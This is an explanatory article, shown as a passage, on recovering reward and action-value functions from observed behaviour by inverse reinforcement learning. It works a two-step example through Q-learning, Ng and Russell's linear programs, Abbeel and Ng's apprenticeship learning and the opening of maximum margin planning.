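# Recovering Action-Value Functions from Observed Behaviour by Inverse Reinforcement Learning

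## Action values and the problem of inferring them

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible over time. Both fields rely on the action-value function, written Q, which gives the long-run reward an agent can expect from taking a particular action in a particular situation. Standard algorithms compute Q when the rewards are available. Inferring Q from behaviour alone is harder, and behaviour usually doesn't fully determine it.

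The practical reason to infer rewards from behaviour is that many are hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its older counterpart in economics, repeat two well-known examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Neither task has an obvious reward function, but people do both every day and a robot could watch them. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Routes computed from that reward improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

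### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states $s$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now.

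"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Write $r_t$ for the reward that the agent receives $t$ steps after starting in state $s$. The state value of a policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onward,

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi(r_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi(r_1) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi(r_2) + \dots,$$

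and the action value is the same quantity with the first action left open:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The agent takes $a$ now, whatever $\pi$ would have recommended, and follows $\pi$ from then on. If it acts as well as possible from then on, the state value becomes the maximum of the action values, and substituting this in gives the Bellman optimality equation:

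$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big(\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The equation defines $Q^*$ even though $Q^*$ appears on both sides, because the right-hand side is a contraction. When it is applied to two candidate functions, the largest gap between the results is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the candidates. Repeating the operation from any starting point therefore leads to a single solution. A problem may have several optimal policies (Watkins and Dayan, 1992, *Q-Learning*), but it has only one $Q^*$. These are hard action values, because the equation assumes the best action at every later step. Soft action values replace the maximum with a smoother function, which suits an agent whose later choices are noisy.

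For example, an agent starts in a first state, where it can leave or continue. Leaving gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Continuing gives no reward and leads to a second state, where the agent can collect or quit. Both actions end the episode, but collecting gives a reward of 2 and quitting gives none. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Hard action value |
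|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | leave | 1 | end | 1 |
| First | continue | 0 | second state | 1.8 |
| Second | collect | 2 | end | 2 |
| Second | quit | 0 | end | 0 |

The calculation goes backwards from the end. Nothing follows "collect", "quit" or "leave", so their action values equal their rewards. The second state is worth 2, the value of the better of its two actions, so "continue" is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The best policy is to continue and then collect, even though continuing gives no immediate reward. A less patient agent, with a discount factor below 0.5, would do best to leave, because "continue" would be worth less than 1.

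### Learning Q when rewards are available

The backward calculation used the transition probabilities and the reward function. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, solves the forward problem without either. The learner keeps a table with one entry for every state and action. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

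$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right].$$

The learner observes two of these terms, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and takes the maximum from its own table. The designer chooses the learning rate $\alpha$, which sets how far the entry moves, and usually $\gamma$ as well. The method is called model-free because the update contains no transition probabilities. It doesn't need them because, over many visits, the sampled next states average out to the sum in the Bellman equation.

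In the two-step example, suppose every entry starts at 0, $\alpha$ is one half, and the learner continues and collects on every pass. The first pass raises "collect" to 1 but leaves "continue" at 0, because the second state's entries were still 0 when the learner updated "continue". After the second pass the entries for "collect" and "continue" are 1.5 and 0.45, and after the third they are 1.75 and 0.9. They approach 2 and 1.8 as later updates carry the value of collecting back to the earlier choice. The entry for "leave" stays at 0 throughout, and the learner can correct it only by trying that action and receiving the reward of 1.

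That last point is the main condition in Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem. They proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A constant rate of one half works in the example only because nothing there is random. The theorem covers tables, and Watkins had already shown that other representations can fail. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, need extra techniques to keep learning stable.

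The maximum in the update is the value of the best next action according to the table's current estimates, whichever action the learner takes next. Q-learning can therefore learn optimal values from exploratory or even poor behaviour. It could also learn them from somebody else's behaviour, if the record included the rewards and covered enough of the alternatives.

### Demonstrations without rewards

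In the inverse problem, the rewards $r$ are missing from the record, so the learner cannot compute the bracketed term in the Q-learning update. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A common formal statement, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses, starts from a Markov decision process without its reward function and a set of trajectories from an expert. In this field, "expert" means whoever produced the behaviour, and the trajectories, also called demonstrations, are the recorded states and actions.

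The learner may not know the transition dynamics $P$ either. That formal statement takes them as known, which is reasonable for a board game but much less so for driving on a motorway. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, assume less. Their learner has the expert's recorded transitions, and perhaps some from other sources, but cannot ask the expert what it would do elsewhere.

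One response is to copy the expert's actions without inferring rewards. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a classifier or regression model, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as its correct label. It needs no transition probabilities and no further interaction with the environment. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that its weakness comes from applying supervised learning to a sequence of decisions in which each action can affect later states. For example, a wrong turn puts a driver on a road that may appear nowhere in the demonstrations, where further mistakes are more likely.

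How quickly these errors accumulate depends on the setting. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the gap between training error and error in use grows at most with the square of the number of steps when states and actions are discrete, but can grow exponentially in continuous control. A mismatch between learner and expert may be more to blame than a shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested cloning where the expert had information that the learner lacked, and performance got markedly worse as tasks became longer. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little such effect when the learner could represent the expert's policy.

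A second weakness is that even a perfect copy of the expert's policy can fail when the dynamics change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a cloned policy, which depends on the dynamics in which the expert acted, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to new ones. Suppose the second state in the two-step example becomes unreachable, so that "continue" ends the episode and still gives no reward. A clone of the original expert would still continue and get 0. An agent that had the rewards would recalculate and leave with a reward of 1.

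### Why recover Q

A reward alone does not specify how an agent should act. Finding a policy for that reward is the forward problem, and most inverse methods solve it many times. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes the usual procedure: propose a reward, train a policy on it, compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, adjust the reward, and repeat until the two agree. The paper instead estimates a soft version of Q directly from the demonstrations, which removes the loop.

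An agent with an action-value function Q can act without planning by taking the action with the highest value in its current state. Q also shows how much value each mistake loses, which a deterministic policy does not. In the two-step example, leaving instead of continuing loses 0.8, while quitting instead of collecting loses 2. A policy cloned from the same behaviour does not show that the second mistake is worse.

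Q also leads back to a reward. Moving one term of the Bellman optimality equation to the other side gives

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This is the inverse Bellman operator for hard action values, which subtracts the discounted value of the state an action leads to from the value of the action. For "continue" the result is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, the reward in the table. The other three actions end the episode, so there is nothing to subtract. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses a related version that replaces the maximum over actions with the average value under a fixed policy. For any such policy, there is a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and Q-functions.

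The formula gives a reward $r_Q$ for any bounded function $Q$ of states and actions. When $r_Q$ is used as the reward in the Bellman optimality equation, the equation adds back exactly the term that the operator subtracted, so $Q$ satisfies it. By the contraction property, no other function does, so $Q$ is the optimal action-value function for $r_Q$. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives this short proof for continuous functions. Piot and colleagues conclude for imitation that if a scoring function ranks the expert's action highest in every state, then those scores are the optimal action values for some reward, and the expert's policy is optimal for that reward. An algorithm can therefore search among action-value functions directly, without solving a decision problem for each candidate. It also follows that the Bellman equation rules out no candidate unless the algorithm assumes something about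 the reward.

When $P$ is unknown, one recorded transition can take the place of the sum. Piot and colleagues use $Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is correct on average for any fixed $Q$, but its absolute value tends to be too large when transitions are random. Demonstrations also contain no transitions for actions the expert never took. A record of "continue, collect" does not show where "leave" leads, and without that knowledge even a complete table of action values does not yield the reward for leaving.

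A smaller limit applies to rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the action, as when a gamble pays only if it is won. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that Q then determines the expected reward for each action in each state, but not how that reward is distributed over the possible next states. In the gamble, Q determines the expected payment but not which outcome pays.

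Some recent work focuses on inferring Q. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) learn a probability distribution over optimal action values and derive from it a distribution over rewards, so the result includes a measure of uncertainty. They tested the method on gridworlds, a lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games. It is the first Bayesian method of this kind to train from raw pixels.

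Action values do not transfer directly to new dynamics. Once the door to the second state is locked, the value of 1.8 for "continue" is wrong, and an agent that relies on it makes the same mistake as the clone. The agent first has to recover the rewards by applying the inverse Bellman operator with the old transitions, which gives 0 for continuing and 1 for leaving, and then solve the new problem. This works only if its original Q was correct.

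### What "continue, collect" leaves open

Suppose an observer sees the expert continue and then collect, and assumes that the expert acts optimally. Then "continue" must be worth at least as much as "leave", and "collect" at least as much as "quit". By the argument above, any four numbers that satisfy both inequalities are the optimal action values of some reward. The values 1, 1.8, 2 and 0 are one of infinitely many such sets, and watching the expert repeat the same actions, however often, would not narrow them down.

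One set consists of four zeros. If every reward is zero, then every action value is zero and all behaviour is optimal, including "continue, collect". *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* mentions this all-zero reward as the trivial case of a general difficulty that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The difficulty is that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

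Ruling out ties excludes the all-zero action values but leaves most of the ambiguity. Suppose the action values are 5 for "leave", 6 for "continue", 0 for "collect" and −1 for "quit". The inverse Bellman operator turns them into rewards of 5, 6, 0 and −1. An expert with these rewards also continues and then collects, but it continues because that action itself has a high reward, and the second state has no value to it. It behaves identically to the original expert while the door is open, but when the door is locked, the original expert leaves and this one still continues. An observer who inferred the wrong action values could therefore explain every demonstration and still predict the wrong action when the door is locked. Seeing the expert in a second environment can help, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites recent results in which demonstrations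 under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics resolve the ambiguity.

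## Ng and Russell's first algorithms and apprenticeship learning, 2000 to 2004

An observer who watches the expert continue and then collect learns two inequalities between action values, and infinitely many rewards satisfy both. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the full set of such rewards for a finite problem and gives a rule for picking one. Rawat and Rust recount that Ng and Russell wanted to use inferred rewards to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that behave well in a particular domain. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng pursued the second use in 2004 and proved that their agent performs about as well as the expert even if the reward it has inferred is wrong.

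### The condition for a known policy to be optimal

Suppose the problem has finitely many states, and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the action that the expert takes in every state. The expert's policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when its own action has the highest action value everywhere:

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

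If the inequality failed in some state, the expert could do better by changing its action there. If it holds everywhere, the state value $V^\pi$ equals the maximum of the action values, so $Q^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts the proof of Ng and Russell's condition from this inequality. In their finite version the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state, so the agent receives it whichever action it takes:

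$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

$R(s)$ and $\gamma$ appear on both sides of the inequality and cancel. The inequality therefore requires only that the expert's action lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to.

To write this for all states at once, number the actions separately in each state so that the expert's choice is always $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose rows hold the next-state probabilities under action $a$, and let $R$ and $V$ be the vectors of rewards and of the expert's state values. The expert's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. Substituting it into the comparison gives the condition in the form that Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*,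 derive:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every row.

The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so each entry is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when the expert starts from another. The condition therefore requires the expert's visits to yield at least as much reward as the visits it would make if it took one different action and then returned to its usual policy.

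With $m$ states and $k$ actions, the condition is a set of $m(k-1)$ linear inequalities in $m$ unknown rewards. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, so the inequalities don't determine the scale of the reward. Every constant reward, including all zeros, satisfies them.

### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the expert's choices are clearly better than the alternatives. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes their objective as the difference between the value of the best action and that of the next-best action, summed over all states. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) places the method in a wider family that uses convex programming to find the objective behind an observed solution. A second preference is for rewards that are small and mostly zero. Together they give the program

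$$\max_R \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \; - \; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1,$$

subject to the optimality condition and to a bound on the absolute value of each reward. Here $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of $P_a$, $\lVert R \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute rewards, and the designer chooses the penalty $\lambda$. Each term of the first sum, multiplied by $\gamma$, is a gap between two action values. Without the bound, the program could increase the gaps forever by scaling up the reward.

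The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but a standard technique replaces them with extra variables. For the minimum, the program adds one variable per state and constrains it to be no larger than any gap in that state. Maximising the sum of these variables raises each one to the smallest gap in its state. The absolute values are handled similarly, and the result is an ordinary linear program, for which a solver can find a global optimum.

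In the two-step example the rewards belong to actions. If they belonged only to the two states, "collect" and "quit" would have equal values, because both end the episode. Zhu and colleagues note that the method extends easily to rewards for actions, in which case the immediate rewards no longer cancel. Writing $r$ for the four unknown rewards, the gap in the first state is $r(\text{continue}) + 0.9\, r(\text{collect}) - r(\text{leave})$, and the gap in the second is $r(\text{collect}) - r(\text{quit})$. Their sum is

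$$r(\text{continue}) + 1.9\, r(\text{collect}) - r(\text{leave}) - r(\text{quit}).$$

With rewards bounded by 2 and no penalty, the program sets the two rewards with positive signs to 2 and the other two to −2. The gaps are then 2 + 1.8 + 2 = 5.8 and 2 + 2 = 4.

| | True | No penalty | Penalty between 1 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for leave | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Reward for continue | 0 | 2 | 0 |
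| Reward for collect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward for quit | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Value lost by leaving | 0.8 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Value lost by quitting | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The unpenalised reward explains the behaviour perfectly, but it makes leaving a worse mistake than quitting, when quitting is worse under the true reward. It also gives the wrong answer when the door to the second state is locked, because an agent with this reward would still prefer "continue", at 2, to "leave", at −2.

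The size of the penalty determines which rewards stay nonzero. A unit of reward for collecting adds 1.9 to the sum of the gaps, because it widens the gap in the second state by 1 and the gap in the first by 0.9. A unit change in any other reward adds only 1. A penalty below 1 therefore changes nothing, a penalty between 1 and 1.9 keeps only the reward for collecting, and a penalty above 1.9 sets every reward to zero. The middle range gives a much better answer here, with three of the four rewards correct, but it misses the reward for leaving. With the door locked, the agent would therefore be indifferent between its two actions.

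Zhu and colleagues prove that every such problem has a critical penalty, and that the zero reward is a solution whenever the penalty is at or above it. They search by repeated halving for a value just below the critical penalty, which gives the simplest reward that still explains something. This preference for simplicity is an assumption about the expert. Rawat and Rust cite a later result that makes it explicit by showing that the margin method finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, a probability distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The penalty did well in the example because two of the four true rewards are zero.

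Ng and Russell first tested the program on a 5 × 5 grid with a single rewarded square. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces their finding that the estimated reward becomes simpler as the penalty increases. Zhu and colleagues ran the program on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The program took 1.65 seconds to recover a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, whereas a random reward would score about 0.

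The optimal policy for that recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94 per cent of states. The constraints force the expert's policy to be optimal but allow ties, and where two actions have equal value, a planner may pick the one the expert did not. The two policies can differ only because of such ties or rounding in the solver.

Two of the program's requirements are hard to meet outside such tests. First, the expert must act optimally for one fixed reward. Zhu and colleagues note that a laboratory animal may pursue one subgoal after another, and the program is then likely to return zero because the recorded actions conflict. They divide the record into periods and fit a separate reward to each. Second, the transition probabilities must be correct. According to *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), no earlier method guaranteed that a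 reward computed from estimated transitions would make the policy optimal under the real ones. The paper proves this guarantee for a related program based on a support vector machine, which also did better than Ng and Russell's program in the paper's experiments.

### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

A separate reward for every state is impossible when the states are continuous, as with the position and speed of a car. Ng and Russell's second algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of features,

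$$R(s) = \alpha_1 \phi_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_d \phi_d(s),$$

where the designer chooses the functions $\phi_i$ and the algorithm looks for the weights $\alpha_i$. Values add up in the same way as rewards. If $V_i^\pi$ is what the expert's policy would earn were feature $i$ the whole reward, then $V^\pi = \alpha_1 V_1^\pi + \dots + \alpha_d V_d^\pi$, and the problem is still linear in the unknowns.

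An infinite state space would produce infinitely many inequalities, so the algorithm imposes them only at a sample of states. The chosen features may also be unable to express any nontrivial reward under which the expert is exactly optimal, so the algorithm allows violations but counts them double in the objective.

Ng and Russell tried this version on the mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. The true reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top. They restricted the inferred reward to functions of the car's position, and it distinguished the hilltop from the rest of the track. When they changed the task to parking at the bottom of the valley, the algorithm again recovered most of the reward's shape, with an error near the right-hand end of the track.

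The third algorithm needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which Ng and Russell considered the more realistic case. The observer no longer knows what the expert would do in every state, so it compares whole policies from the starting state instead of writing an inequality for each state. In The Gradient's description, the algorithm starts with a random policy and estimates the values of that policy and the expert's separately for each feature. A linear program then chooses the weights that maximise the expert's advantage over the policies found so far. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best policy for those weights, and the loop repeats with that policy added to the list.

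This version never compares the expert's action with another action in the same state. The inference step no longer uses action values, which appear only if the forward solver uses them. Ng and Russell tested the loop on a continuous grid, a unit square in which each action moved the agent 0.2 with some noise and the reward was 1 in one corner region. With a reward built from Gaussian bumps, the loop produced reasonable solutions, but there was no way to tell from the method how many rounds it would need. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), procedures that add constraints one at a time have no guarantees in general.

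### Apprenticeship learning step by step

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave a guarantee for a loop of this kind. Their motivating example was motorway driving, which they could do competently, but they did not believe they could write down how a good driver weighs following distance against speed or choice of lane. They assumed that the expert's true reward is $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1, and $w^*$ is a list of unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

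The central quantity is the vector of feature expectations, the expected discounted sum of each feature along the trajectories of a policy:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right).$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected discounted reward from the start is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where the feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ describe what the policy does and the weights $w^*$ give the value of each feature. An observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, by averaging over recorded trajectories, without knowing the reward.

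The method works equally well with features of actions. Suppose the two-step example has four features, one each for "leave", "continue", "collect" and "quit", in that order. The expert continues first and collects one step later, so $\mu_E = (0, 1, 0.9, 0)$. A policy that leaves has feature expectations $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and one that continues and then quits has $(0, 1, 0, 0.9)$.

The algorithm, in its max-margin form, searches for a policy whose feature expectations are within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's:

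1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, that maximise the margin $t$ by which the expert beats every policy found so far, so that $w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu_j + t$ for every earlier policy $j$.
3. Stop if $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem with reward $w \cdot \phi$ to get a new policy.
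5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and return to step 2.

The second step resembles Ng and Russell's linear program, but the limit on the length of $w$ makes it a quadratic program. A support vector machine uses the same calculation to separate two classes of points. Here, the expert's point is in one class and all the earlier policies are in the other. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the whole method in these terms, with step 2 training a classifier to tell the expert from the policies found so far, and step 4 searching for a policy that the classifier would classify as the expert.

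If the first policy in the two-step example is to leave, then $\mu_E - \mu_0$ is $(-1, 1, 0.9, 0)$, and scaling this vector to length 1 gives weights of about −0.60, 0.60, 0.54 and 0. The best policy for that reward is to continue and collect. Its feature expectations equal the expert's, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops after one forward solution. If the first policy is instead to continue and quit, the weights are about 0, 0, 0.71 and −0.71, and the algorithm again finds the expert's policy after one forward solution.

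The two runs differ only in their arbitrary starting policy, yet they return the same behaviour with different rewards. Their action values also differ. With the first reward, leaving loses 1.68 and quitting loses 0.54, while with the second, leaving loses 0.64 and quitting loses 1.41. The first reward even penalises leaving, which is worth 1 to the expert.

The projection variant avoids the quadratic program. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\mu_0$. After each forward solution, it moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line from $\bar\mu$ to the newest policy's feature expectations. The next weights are $\mu_E - \bar\mu$, and the length of that vector is the margin in the stopping rule.

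Both variants return a list of policies. A designer can inspect them and choose one, or the algorithm can mix them so that the average of their feature expectations is as close as possible to $\mu_E$. To use the mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout.

### Why matching is enough

Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy, or a mixture, whose feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Under the true reward, the difference between its value and the expert's is

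$$\left| w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E \right| \le \lVert w^* \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the assumption that the weights have length at most 1. The argument doesn't depend on the value of $w^*$, so the agent does about as well as the expert whichever permitted weights the expert has. The expert doesn't have to be optimal for the argument to hold, so an agent that learns from a bad driver will drive about as badly.

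By the same argument, the method cannot identify the reward. In the two-step example, the expert's value is $w(\text{continue}) + 0.9\, w(\text{collect})$. The weights on "leave" and "quit" do not appear because the expert never takes those actions, and a policy that matches the expert never takes them either. The action value of leaving is $w(\text{leave})$, so exact matching gives no information about it beyond the inequality that follows if the expert is optimal.

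An observer who knows the transitions and the expert's policy could compute the feature expectations $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ from any starting state and action. The expert's action values would then be $Q^\pi(s,a) = w^* \cdot \mu^\pi(s,a)$. The observer would still lack $w^*$, but the guarantee holds because the algorithm doesn't require it.

The guarantee would be of little use if the loop ran forever. Abbeel and Ng prove that both variants stop after at most

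$$O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\, \log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof is geometric. Each new policy is optimal for the reward that points from $\bar\mu$ towards $\mu_E$, so in that direction its feature expectations lie at least as far out as the expert's. The line from $\bar\mu$ to the new point must therefore pass closer to $\mu_E$ than $\bar\mu$ does. While the distance is still above $\varepsilon$, each round shrinks it by a factor of at most $\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$, and it cannot have started above $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$.

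A second theorem covers the error from estimating $\mu_E$ on a finite record. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert if the number of trajectories is at least

$$\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\, \log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of states, which is the main attraction of working with features. It is still conservative, and requires about 100,000 trajectories for 64 features, 95 per cent confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value.

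Everything so far assumes that the features capture what the expert cares about. If the true reward contains a part that no weighting of the features can express, the agent's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest size of that part. For example, a driver may slow down near schools while the features record only lanes and collisions. An agent could then match the driver on every feature and still speed past schools.

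### The gridworld and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment used grids of 128 by 128 cells, in which a move failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 square regions with one feature per region, and gave each region a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. The projection variant approached the expert slightly faster than the max-margin variant.

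They then varied the number of expert trajectories. Apprenticeship learning needed only a few to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than the three simpler methods they tried. One of these copied the expert in any state that appeared in the expert's trajectories and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, based on either the expert's most frequent action there or the frequencies of all its actions. These rules were too crude to reach the expert's level. When they gave the apprenticeship learning algorithm the locations of the regions that carried rewards, it needed even fewer trajectories.

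The comparison somewhat favours apprenticeship learning, because its forward solver used the exact transition probabilities, which the simpler methods did not use, and the true reward was exactly linear in the features. The experiment does show how much those two pieces of knowledge help when demonstrations are scarce.

The second experiment was a motorway simulation in which the agent's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. The agent could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The algorithm then ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

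| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

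The two middle columns show the expectations of the collision feature, on a scale where 1 would mean constant collision. Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm qualitatively reproduced every driving style. They could not measure performance against a true reward because the drivers never specified one.

In the last two rows, the drivers collided equally often, one on purpose and the other because it never left the middle lane. The algorithm gave collisions a substantial positive weight in the first case and almost none in the second, where the weight on the middle lane was 0.81. The weights reflected the drivers' intentions here, although the theory does not guarantee that they will. The weights for the nice style also put the lanes in the intended order, with 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, though the last two barely differ.

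### The two approaches compared

| | Ng and Russell, known policy | Ng and Russell, trajectories | Abbeel and Ng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | the expert's action in every state, the transitions | trajectories, features, a forward solver | trajectories, features, a forward solver |
| Returned | a reward | a reward | a set of policies or a mixture |
| Where Q appears | in the constraints and the objective | at most inside the forward solver | at most inside the forward solver |
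| Forward solutions | none | one per round, with no bound on the rounds | one per round, with a proven bound |

Ng and Russell's first program avoids the forward problem because it is given the policy in every state. Computing that policy's value for a given reward takes one set of linear equations and no search for better behaviour. An algorithm that has only trajectories must find out what a candidate reward would lead an agent to do, and these methods can do so only by solving the forward problem again for each candidate. This takes little computation on a small grid, but in a large problem a single forward solution may be a research project of its own.

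All three methods also rely on a margin. According to Rawat and Rust, later critics objected that using a margin assumes the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative, when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. Maximum margin planning kept the margin but made it larger for policies that differ more from the expert's, while maximum entropy methods replaced it with a model of noisy choice.

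Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the expert acted. If someone locks the door to the second state, no policy can match the expert's feature expectation of 0.9 for collecting. The agent needs a reward to replan, and the weights from its last round are a poor substitute. In the run that began with the policy of leaving, those weights were 0.60 on continuing and −0.60 on leaving, so an agent using them would walk up to the locked door and earn nothing.

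## Large margins, from planning to classification, 2006 to 2016

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learns in one environment, and its guarantee applies only there. A robot that drives across open country faces a new map, start and goal each day, with no demonstrated route for them. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) designed a method that learns from routes on several maps and then plans on maps it has not seen. Over the next decade, researchers applied the margin to single actions instead of whole routes, so the scores their algorithms learned could be read as action values.

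### Maximum margin planning

Mobile robots often have a perception system that describes the terrain and a planner that finds the lowest-cost path across it. Engineers had to convert the descriptions into costs by hand, adjusting many settings and watching how the robot behaved. Maximum margin planning learns that conversion from demonstrated routes. A cost is a negative reward, so learning costs also means learning a reward.

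Each training example $i$ has its own map, features and demonstrated policy $\pi_i^E$. The same weights $w$ apply to every map, so the value of a policy $\pi$ on map $i$ is $w \cdot \mu_i(\pi)$, where $\mu_i(\pi)$ are its feature expectations there. The designer also supplies a loss $L_i(\pi)$ that measures how far a policy departs from the expert's. This loss must be a sum of penalties, one for each state and action, weighted by the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action. For a route, the loss can be the number of places the planner visits that the expert did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count so that routes near the expert's incurred a smaller loss.

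The expert's policy should then beat every alternative by a margin at least as large as that alternative's loss:

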